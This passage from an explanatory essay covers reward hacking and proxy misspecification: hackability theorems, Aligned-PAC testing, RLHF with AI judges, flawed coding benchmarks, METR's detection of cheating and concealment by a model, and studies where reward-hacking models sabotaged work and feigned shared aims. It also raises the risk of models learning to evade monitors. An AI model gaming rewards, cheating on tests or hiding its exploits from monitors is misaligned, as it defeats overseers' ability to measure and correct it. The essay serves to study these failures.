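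Changing the target removed most of the gap by that measure, but the measure is also a proxy. The count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, and people who seldom see a doctor probably get fewer of them, so the count may understate their need, as cost does. Health systems also assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme. If the true objective is benefit, the 84% or 86% doesn't show how much closer the new target came to it. The researchers could find and reduce the bias only because they had both the algorithm's scores and separate records of patients' health, which outsiders rarely get.

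### When can a proxy never mislead?

Whether a proxy can be unhackable, in the sense that Skalse and colleagues defined, depends on which behaviours are available to the system. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its expected true reward is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$, with later steps usually counting for less. A proxy is hackable if it scores one policy above another while the true reward ranks them the other way round.

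Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable if the robot can only clean a room or leave it. Cleaning both counted rooms is worth at least 2 to the owner, and cleaning just one of them is worth at most 2, even if the robot also cleans the kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values more.

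The proxy with two rooms also becomes hackable if the robot can clean a room some of the time:

| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic and the kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Always clean the attic, and the bedroom half of the time | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning a policy and all those whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. In such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Any useful simplification of the true reward can therefore be hacked.

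The proof relies on $J$ being a weighted sum of the frequencies $F^{\pi}$. In an open set, the system can shift these frequencies slightly in any direction that the environment allows. The true reward and the proxy each rise fastest in some direction. If these directions differ, some small shift raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. If they are the same, the two rewards rank every policy alike.

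Considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem, even though a well-trained system is unlikely to end up with a bad one. The set of all policies within some small distance of the highest reward still contains an open set, and so does the set of policies that almost always take the same action in each situation.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, when the system is limited to a finite number of policies, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to that reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to the theorem, that the policies' frequencies must not all lie on a single line. If they did, a reward could only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order, or as all equal.

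The finite result is of limited use to a designer. The proof starts from the true reward and changes it gradually until two policies are tied, just before they swap places. The reward at that point is the unhackable proxy. The designer would need to know the true reward to construct it, and it may differ from the true reward only in treating two policies as equally good. Simplifying a reward by intuition is risky even with finitely many policies. If cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the number of clean rooms is an unhackable proxy. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy becomes hackable, because cleaning the other two rooms gives a higher count but is worth only 2.5.

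Many real systems fall between these cases. An image search that returns one picture from a fixed collection has a finite number of choices for each query. Training can change a language model's word probabilities by tiny amounts, but the model has far fewer parameters than possible input texts, so the policies it can represent may contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues show that only some infinite sets of this kind allow unhackable proxies.

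A correct reward doesn't remove the problem if the system misunderstands how the world works. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* considers systems that plan with a learned model of the effects of their actions. It proves that when the set of policies contains an open set and the choice of policy matters under both the model and reality, the model either ranks all the policies correctly or puts some pair in the wrong order. With finitely many policies, the conditions that guarantee that an unhackable proxy exists don't guarantee that there is an imperfect model that puts no pair in the wrong order.

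### Testing a system on requirements it hasn't seen

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose replacing the single proxy with many requirements and testing whether a system that meets some of them also meets others. Their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, extends probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard theory in which a learner sees random examples and should, with high probability, do nearly as well as possible on new examples from the same source. PAC learning shows whether success carries over to new examples, but not whether the loss measures what people want.

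In Aligned-PAC learning, each requirement has a loss $\ell$, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations in which it applies, and a threshold $\tau$ for the highest acceptable average loss. The requirements themselves come from a distribution $\mathcal{T}$. The aim is a system $h$ with a low probability of violating a randomly drawn requirement,

$$P_{(\ell,\mathcal{D},\tau)\sim\mathcal{T}}\Bigl[\,E_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[\ell(h,x)] > \tau\,\Bigr].$$

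Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua explain the thresholds with a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. To use invented numbers, suppose one situation in 1,000 involves a hazard, and model A's loss is 0.01 lower than model B's in ordinary driving but 0.5 higher in hazards. A's average loss is about 0.0095 lower, so A looks better, although it is far more dangerous. If hazards have their own requirement, A may fail it, and imitating people more closely on empty roads can't make up for that.

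To measure how well success carries over, they take the amount by which the average loss exceeds the threshold, square it, and count it as zero if the requirement is met. The misalignment gap is the average of this squared violation over all requirements, minus its average over the requirements used in training. If all losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, engineers can estimate the gap to within $\epsilon$, with a probability of failure of at most $\delta$, by testing $N$ fresh requirements on $k$ examples each, where

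$$N = \left\lceil \frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\epsilon^2} \right\rceil, \qquad k = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\epsilon} \right\rceil.$$

They also make $N$ random draws from the training requirements and test each on $k$ fresh examples. For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, $k$ is 10 and $\ln(4/\delta)$ is about 4.382, so $N$ is $8 \times 4.382 / 0.01$, rounded up to 3,506. The test therefore takes 3,506 fresh requirements and $2 \times 3{,}506 \times 10 = 70{,}120$ fresh examples.

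The allowed error of 0.1 is split into 0.05 for each of the two averages. Half of each share covers chance differences between the requirements drawn, which shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The other half covers a bias from using few examples. This bias arises because a system that exactly meets a threshold will exceed it in some samples of ten and stay below it in others, but the squared violation counts only the samples above. With $k$ examples the bias is at most $1/(4k)$, which is 0.025 for ten.

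An error of 0.1 is coarse on this scale. A system that missed every requirement by 0.3 would have an average squared violation of only 0.09, so the test might not distinguish it from a system that met them all. Reducing the error to 0.01 requires 350,563 fresh requirements and about 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a method that needs far fewer examples when high accuracy is required, but they prove that, in the worst case, the number of fresh requirements must grow in proportion to $1/\epsilon^2$ for any method.

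A simpler test answers a narrower question with far fewer examples. Engineers draw 60 fresh requirements, check each on 35 examples (2,100 in total) and accept the system only if it passes all 60. A system that violates more than 10% of all requirements by more than 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of passing. However, a system that only just meets its requirements can fail by chance.

Both tests only measure a finished system. If engineers use the results to adjust the system or to choose between several, they need fresh requirements to test the outcome. For training, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose training a series of models, each time giving more weight to the requirements that the previous ones met worst, and then picking one of the models at random whenever the system is used. They prove that the combination meets all the training requirements on average, provided that some single model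 could meet them all by some margin and that every training run comes close enough to the best result for its weights. For 100 requirements, a margin of 0.1 after allowing for imperfect training, and a failure probability of 0.05, their bound shows that 24,355 training runs are enough, though fewer may do. They leave open how many training requirements are needed before success extends to unseen ones.

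All of these guarantees assume that the distribution of requirements represents what people want. The 492 requests that Enser and colleagues collected from picture libraries are close to a sample from such a distribution, since each describes something a real person wanted to find. But that sample is only a seventh of the size the first test needs, and it leaves out anything people didn't ask for because they thought no library could supply it. A test can also miss a requirement that is rare but very important. If a requirement has a probability of one in 10,000, a test with 3,506 draws has about a 70% chance of missing it. Engineers could give such a requirement more weight, but only if they had thought of it.

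Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that people can express their intentions much more easily through many specific requirements than through a single formula. This seems right, and adding a missing requirement is also easier than repairing a flawed formula. They suggest having an AI agent write requirements, but warn that it may have the same blind spots as the system being tested. Some requirements also conflict, as when some college applicants need to hear about grants and others would rather not, and someone still has to decide between them.

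### What "intrinsic" could mean

The claim that the gap is intrinsic to learning from a proxy could mean that some gap always exists, that nobody can reduce it, or that it must do harm.

Learning from a proxy does not always leave a gap. Proof checking leaves none, at least when the person has stated the right theorem, and neither does the hinge loss if the system can represent any rule and the labels are right. For open-ended tasks, the claim that a gap always exists is well supported. Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that any informative proxy that doesn't match the true ranking exactly can mislead a system with enough freedom. Because feedback reveals limited information, a designer is unlikely to obtain an exact match, or to recognise one.

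The health-care study contradicts the claim that nobody can reduce the gap. The unhackability theorem doesn't support that claim either, because it only classifies proxies as hackable or unhackable. A proxy that misranks two nearly identical policies counts as hackable, just like one that ranks almost all policies in the wrong order. However, a particular remedy can stop helping. Better features don't help when a photograph contains no trace of its date, for example, and only a different remedy will then reduce the gap further.

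Whether a gap must do harm depends on what counts as harm. For Skalse and colleagues, one misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable. *Correlated Proxies* calls a proxy hackable only if optimising it fully can leave the true reward below that of the baseline behaviour. Suppose a careless cleaner does each of the three rooms half of the time, for an average true reward of 1.5. A robot that optimises the proxy for the attic and bedroom always cleans those two but may never clean the kitchen. The true reward is then 2, which is still above 1.5, so by that paper's definition this is not reward hacking. But if the robot replaces a cleaner who does each room 90% of the time, the true reward can fall from 2.7 to 2. The proxy is the same in both cases. If each cleaner's choices for the three rooms are independent, the proxy's correlation with the true reward under the cleaner's behaviour is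 also the same, at 0.82.

Some proofs also rule out this kind of harm under certain conditions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a system that fully optimises a proxy repaired by the paper's method can't do worse than the baseline. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a tolerance to its strict definition and derives how far ahead a system can plan with an imperfect model before serious misrankings become possible.

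Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues built flawed proxies by hand and optimised them, and reward hacking appeared in five of the nine settings. Pan and colleagues designed the proxies to study the problem, so this proportion is not an estimate of how often reward hacking occurs elsewhere. But the other four settings show that a system can optimise a flawed proxy without reward hacking, at least with the amount of optimisation used in those experiments.

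## What follows for the training of AI systems?

Larger AI judges have brought the most consistent improvement in recent training experiments, though they have not closed the gap. Results have been mixed for letting a judge reason before its verdict, giving it written criteria, and keeping the trained model close to its starting point. Automatic tests remove the need for a judge, but they are proxies too, and two audits in 2026 found serious faults in widely used ones.

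### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's comparisons into a score and then trains a language model to raise that score. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Engineers take a language model that can already follow instructions and have it write several answers to each of many prompts.
2. People read pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
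3. Engineers fit a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats for many rounds.

The reward model's training relies on the Bradley-Terry formula. If people preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\ln \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)}+e^{r(x,y^-)}}.$$

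If the reward model gives the preferred answer a 2 and the other a 1, the loss is 0.31. If it reverses the scores, the loss is 1.31, and the next adjustment towards the order people chose is larger.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, whose last step includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

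Several experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Suppose the language model writes four answers to one prompt, and they score 1, 2, 2 and 7. GRPO subtracts the group's average (3) from each score and divides by the standard deviation (about 2.3). The results are −0.9, −0.4, −0.4 and 1.7, so training makes the fourth answer more likely and the other three less likely. If the score of 7 was a mistake and the answers that scored 2 were the best, this round made the model worse.

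### How far the comparison with retrieval goes

RLHF has a counterpart for each part of image search with relevance feedback.

| Image search | RLHF |
|---|---|
| Query | Prompt |
| Pictures in the collection | Answers the language model could write |
| Similarity function | Reward model |
| Relevance marks | Preference comparisons |
| Ranking the collection again | Changing the language model |

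Relevance feedback and reward models both learn a score from a limited number of judgements and apply it to items that nobody has judged. But relevance feedback adapts to one search at a time. When the set designer marks period interiors, the system adjusts its weights for her, then starts afresh for the magazine editor. A reward model usually serves many users at once, so anything about them that isn't in the prompt becomes hidden context.

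Someone searching for pictures of sunsets sees each new set of results and can reject a picture of an orange. In RLHF, people often finish comparing answers before the optimisation starts. Engineers then use the reward model to score answers unlike any that people compared, and nobody corrects its mistakes.

Errors in a proxy do more damage in RLHF than in image retrieval, because training changes what the model produces, while a search engine's collection stays the same. If a reward model scores confident-sounding answers too highly, each round of training makes the answers sound more confident.

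### Larger judges and reasoning judges

In many recent systems, a language model acts as the reward model. It reads one or two answers and gives a score or a verdict, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. Making the model larger or letting it reason is equivalent to using better features in image retrieval, because the model can then respond to more of what is in an answer.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested both changes on story writing. They first trained a reference judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They used its verdicts to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each small judge, they trained a story-writing model on its choices between pairs of new stories. The reference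 judge then compared the results. The ratings from these comparisons use the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 100 points usually means winning 64% of comparisons.

Larger judges led to higher-rated stories. With a judge and a story model of 4 billion parameters each, the stories reached a rating of 1,467. Enlarging the judge to 14 billion parameters raised this to 1,630, while doubling the size of the story model instead raised it to 1,645. These ratings are averages over each run's five best-rated points, for judges that give only a verdict. A judge can therefore be worth enlarging even when it is already as large as the model it trains.

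At every size, the judges that reasoned agreed with the reference judge more often on a fixed set of stories. Yet in seven of eight matched pairings, the judge that gave only a verdict trained the story model to a higher peak score. Its average advantage over all eight pairings was 126 points. Training a judge for longer could also make it worse at training the story model. One reasoning judge agreed with the reference on 79.2% of fixed pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better story model. A benchmark of fixed pairs is therefore a poor way to choose a reward model, because training soon produces stories unlike those in the benchmark.

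Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large reasoning model from OpenAI, as the reference judge and trained smaller judges on its scores for answers to general instructions. Language models trained with non-reasoning judges of up to 14 billion parameters showed the familiar pattern of rising proxy scores and falling reference scores. Models trained with reasoning judges achieved very high reference scores, even when the judge had only 4 billion parameters.

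But the trained models got those high scores by learning to write answers that exploited weaknesses in the reference judge, not by writing better answers. The same answers also misled GPT-4.1, which serves as the judge on a public benchmark. One model with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of its creative writing comparisons there against Gemini 2.0 Flash, and ranked above much stronger systems such as Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. The scores no longer measured the true objective, because the same answers could exploit both the training judge and the judges used to check the results.

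The two studies may disagree because Raychev and colleagues used a reference judge that gives only a verdict, while Liu and colleagues used one that reasons. Liu and colleagues also found that their reasoning judges needed to learn from the reference judge's written reasoning. In each study, the judges that worked most like the reference earned the highest scores from it. If that similarity explains the results, neither study shows which kind of judge is better for people. Raychev and colleagues raise a similar possibility. When they asked a different AI judge to compare the best stories from two pairings, it preferred those from the verdict-only judges in only 42 of 80 cases. In one of those pairings, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only judge opened with the same line, which few readers would want.

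### A check against right answers

School mathematics avoids this difficulty because each problem has a known answer. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained two small language models on such problems in 12 pairings with AI judges. The judges saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the right answer. The table shows results for the larger model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, after 150 training steps with judges from the same family, and for a comparison run that rewarded correct final answers directly.

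| Source of the reward | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with 1.5 billion parameters | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Judge with 3 billion | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Judge with 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| The right answer | no judge | 61% → 65% |

The largest judge prevented the decline but did not produce a gain. In one accepted solution, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. On a larger set of 500 problems, rewarding the right answer raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6, so this model could have learned more from a better reward. The smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, did not clearly improve even when rewarded for right answers. The judges therefore don't explain its failure to improve, although the weakest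 ones made the model much worse.

A judge's quality depends on more than its size. If a judge rejects 80% of wrong answers at the start and 40% later, it has lost half of its original ability to reject them. By this measure, three judges of similar size from different families, all paired with the smaller model, lost 37%, 67% and 85%.

Haosen Wang's results give little support to the idea that the gap in ability between judge and trained model decides how quickly training exploits the judge, as some researchers expect. A judge with 3 billion parameters was over six times the size of the model it trained, and a judge with 7 billion was about five times the size of its model. Yet the smaller judge lost half of its ability to reject wrong answers 3.5 times sooner. The study's 12 pairings are too few to formally separate the effect of the judge's own quality from that of its advantage over the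 trained model, and they provide little evidence about judges much weaker than the systems they assess.

### Fresh comparisons and written criteria

Better feedback would mean asking people again once the model's answers have changed, as a search engine does after each round. In a study reported in the survey by Wang and colleagues, Wolf and colleagues repeatedly retrained reward models with updated human feedback. This slowed over-optimisation, but each further round brought a smaller improvement.

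Judging new answers during training is not enough if the judge is never updated. In the story-writing experiments, the judges compared new stories throughout training but were not updated with judgments from people or the reference judge. The story models lost some of their gains before training ended, an average of 60 rating points with verdict-only judges and 130 with reasoning judges. A frozen judge applies its old standards to new kinds of stories, whereas a person might notice that every story now begins the same way.

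Liu and colleagues gave the non-reasoning judges criteria written by the reference judge, which should have made its standards clearer, but the language models trained with these judges still did badly by those standards. The reference judge's own instructions stressed accuracy, helpfulness and following the request precisely. Liu and colleagues had also added a rule against answers designed to obtain high scores, but the reference judge still gave such answers high scores. The many separate requirements that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose would face the same problem if an AI judge had to decide whether each one was met.

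Engineers can also tell the model the criteria during training. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four openly available models on programming tasks whose scoring had known flaws, described the flaws to the models and explicitly asked them not to exploit them (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). All four learned to exploit the flaws under most training settings. In a similar experiment, Yudelson and Ivanov added a strongly worded prohibition partway through training (*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*). Reward hacking fell briefly and then returned. The instruction described the true objective, but training reinforces whatever earns reward, and ignoring the instruction still earned more.

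### Limits on optimisation

If a proxy fails only when a model optimises it too far, engineers could limit the optimisation. The standard method is the KL penalty. Raychev and colleagues tried five strengths of a similar penalty, and the best reference rating was about 378 with the strongest and at least 1,122 with the weakest. Liu and colleagues also saw no benefit from a penalty and left it out of their main experiments.

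A penalty on how far training moves a model can still help once the model has passed its peak, but it doesn't steer the model in a good direction. In the range that Raychev and colleagues tested, a weaker penalty improved the stories by both the training judge's and the reference judge's standards, so a strong penalty mainly prevented useful learning. Penalties may also have a side effect. When Golechha and colleagues trained one model with a stronger penalty, its written reasoning more often failed to mention the flaw it was exploiting, so anyone monitoring that reasoning would have missed more of the reward hacking.

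Another option is to stop training early. With one reasoning judge, the story model's rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end. With an untrained version of the judge, the rating never got that high but ended at 542, so the trained judge would have been a much better choice if training had stopped in time. But the peak shows up only in the reference ratings. When the true objective is what people want, engineers would have to ask people during training to find the peak, and they could use the answers to correct the reward model as well.

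A more selective limit reduces the reward only where it seems unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* trains several estimators of how good each action is and collects several ratings of it. It reduces the reward for an action when the estimators or the raters disagree. In an invented example, three estimators score one answer 8, 8 and 2 and another 6, 6 and 6. Both average 6, but subtracting the standard deviation leaves about 2.5 for the first and 6 for the second, so training favours the second.

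The paper reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking than with standard methods. But the tests used simple grid worlds and simulated robots, and the raters were three computer programs. The method also relies on the estimators disagreeing when they make errors. If all three gave a long, empty answer an 8, the answer would keep its full score. Reward models trained on similar data may well overrate the same answers, just as GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b shared the weakness that Liu and colleagues' models exploited.

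### Tests of code as proxies

For code and mathematics, engineers can replace the judge with a verifier, such as a test suite. A program then earns the reward by passing the tests, without a reward model. But unlike a sound proof checker with the right theorem, a test suite can reject correct work or accept incomplete work. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* showed how often this happens in a well-known benchmark.

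SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks taken from real problems in open-source software. A model reads a description of the problem and changes the code without seeing the tests, and it succeeds only if all of them pass. Three experts had reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024. For the audit, OpenAI chose 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

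- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the description didn't mention. One required a function with a particular name, so correct solutions that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. One task described a single problem, but its tests also covered two others.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

About 82 of the 500 tasks were therefore impossible or nearly impossible to solve from the description alone. A model that solved all the others would score 83.6%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. Scores could also be too high, because models had seen some of the tasks during training. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least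 one case its reasoning referred to release notes that contained the missing detail.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, with some tests too strict and others too lenient. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If that estimate is right, the leading model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

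This audit also gives some evidence on how well AI helps human judges. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then ran tests and read the code, and a researcher made the final decision on each task. Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task, forming their own view before they looked at the AI analysis. The agent-based review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete work pass, which the engineers identified as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agent-based review in 4.1%. Lenient tests are the ones a model would learn to exploit in training, so the AI help was weakest where a proxy most needs checking. The audit doesn't show how the engineers would have done without AI, and neither review could find faults in tasks that the filter missed.

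Engineers use tests like those in benchmarks to train models as well as to measure them. A model rewarded for passing an overly strict test learns to guess what the test's author had in mind, and one rewarded for passing a lenient test learns to stop when the work is half done.

### Cheating in a measurement of ability

Models can also exploit the tests used to measure them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. Its estimate of the model's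 time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the true objective is finished work. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly, so this rule may understate its ability. Excluding the cheating attempts removes most of the evidence on long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, but METR says it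 did not change any of its conclusions as a result.

### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

The survey by Wang and colleagues proposes a single explanation for failures like these, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. It attributes reward hacking to the interaction of three forces:

- Objective compression reduces many qualities, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, to a single score. Different behaviours then get the same score, as when a valid argument and a fabricated one both end in the right answer.
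- Optimisation amplification pushes the model towards behaviour that the score overrates, since this is often easier than doing the task well.
- Co-adaptation occurs when models and evaluators adjust to each other and settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

The part about compression resembles Pavlidis's point that different pictures can share a histogram. But compression is not always harmful, since a proof checker reduces every proof to a pass or a fail and still identifies the valid ones. Compression does harm when the score treats good and bad work alike, and the hypothesis as Wang and colleagues state it includes no way to measure that in advance. Haosen Wang's experiment suggests a partial measure. Judges whose initial scores separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly tended to lose less of their ability to reject wrong answers during training (rank correlation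 −0.69 over the 12 pairings, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

Amplification has good support from Gao and colleagues' curves and the experiments with AI judges, which show models moving towards answers that a judge overrates. The evidence is mixed for the survey's further claim that reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the largest story model peaked after about 130 steps when trained by a reasoning judge, while a model half its size peaked at around 320. With verdict-only judges, larger story models did better. In the mathematics experiment, the larger of the two models did not exploit the judges more deeply overall.

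Co-adaptation has the least support in these experiments. Liu, Raychev and Haosen Wang used frozen judges, and reward hacking appeared anyway, so it doesn't require an evaluator that adapts. Only Wolf and colleagues updated the evaluator, and their retraining slowed over-optimisation. Updating with people's judgements may differ from updating with another model's, which could pass on that model's blind spots. The survey goes too far in calling reward hacking an "inevitable consequence" of its three forces, since Pan and colleagues' flawed proxies led to it in only five of nine settings. The hypothesis is useful for organising known failures, but it makes few predictions that an experiment could refute.

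### What else models learn from reward hacking

A model that learns to exploit flawed tests might also start to behave badly elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence of this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to Golechha and colleagues, the models first learned about possible exploits from their instructions or from invented documents, then trained on coding tasks of the kind Anthropic uses in its own work. Models that took up reward hacking also did worse on unrelated tests of conduct. Yudelson and Ivanov write that these models cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged work and pretended to share their developers' aims. Three countermeasures worked in the Anthropic study: preventing the reward hacking, adding more varied safety training, and changing the training instructions so that reward hacking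 no longer counted as disobedience.

Outsiders have no access to Anthropic's models or training tasks, so Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly available ones. In one version, they trained four models on about 70,000 invented documents that described the exploits, and then on flawed programming tasks. Two models learned to exploit the flaws, but the wider effects were inconsistent. The most affected model in this version gave misaligned responses 65% of the time in a test about framing a colleague, but at most 5.5% of the time in the other tests with reported rates. Training without any opportunity for reward hacking had also made this model slightly worse, so the increase due to the hacking is uncertain, although it was clear for another model. In a further version that combined the documents with instructions, the largest model became less misaligned.

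The documents may explain part of the effect. In two of the four models, they raised misalignment before any reward hacking took place, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their own model. Yudelson and Ivanov therefore used no documents. They trained two large models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on a wide range of flawed coding tasks and let them discover the exploits themselves. After training, both models often hacked their rewards and also cheated on some new tasks, including a game of chess. But their scores on the six tests of conduct that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used stayed close to zero, about the same as before training.

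Training these two models on examples of bad behaviour did make them broadly misaligned. Yudelson and Ivanov think that reinforcement learning, by contrast, taught them a collection of tricks and a mild tendency to use them, but not a general disposition. They admit that this training may have been too short or too narrow, since nearly all the tasks involved software. The earlier *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a version of OpenAI's o3-mini became more deceptive about its use of tools as it learned to exploit programming tests, while a comparison model became less deceptive. The evidence so far supports the claim that reward hacking spreads to similar tasks. Whether it also changes a model's behaviour elsewhere seems to depend on the model and its training, and these studies differ in too many ways to show which difference matters.

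Monitoring a model for misbehaviour creates another proxy, the amount of misbehaviour found. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment, partly because OpenAI avoids training its models on the content of their written reasoning. But METR warns that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because repeated rounds of training and correction might have taught it to avoid detection. Outside evaluators can't distinguish this from a real improvement by testing only the finished model, so METR says they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.
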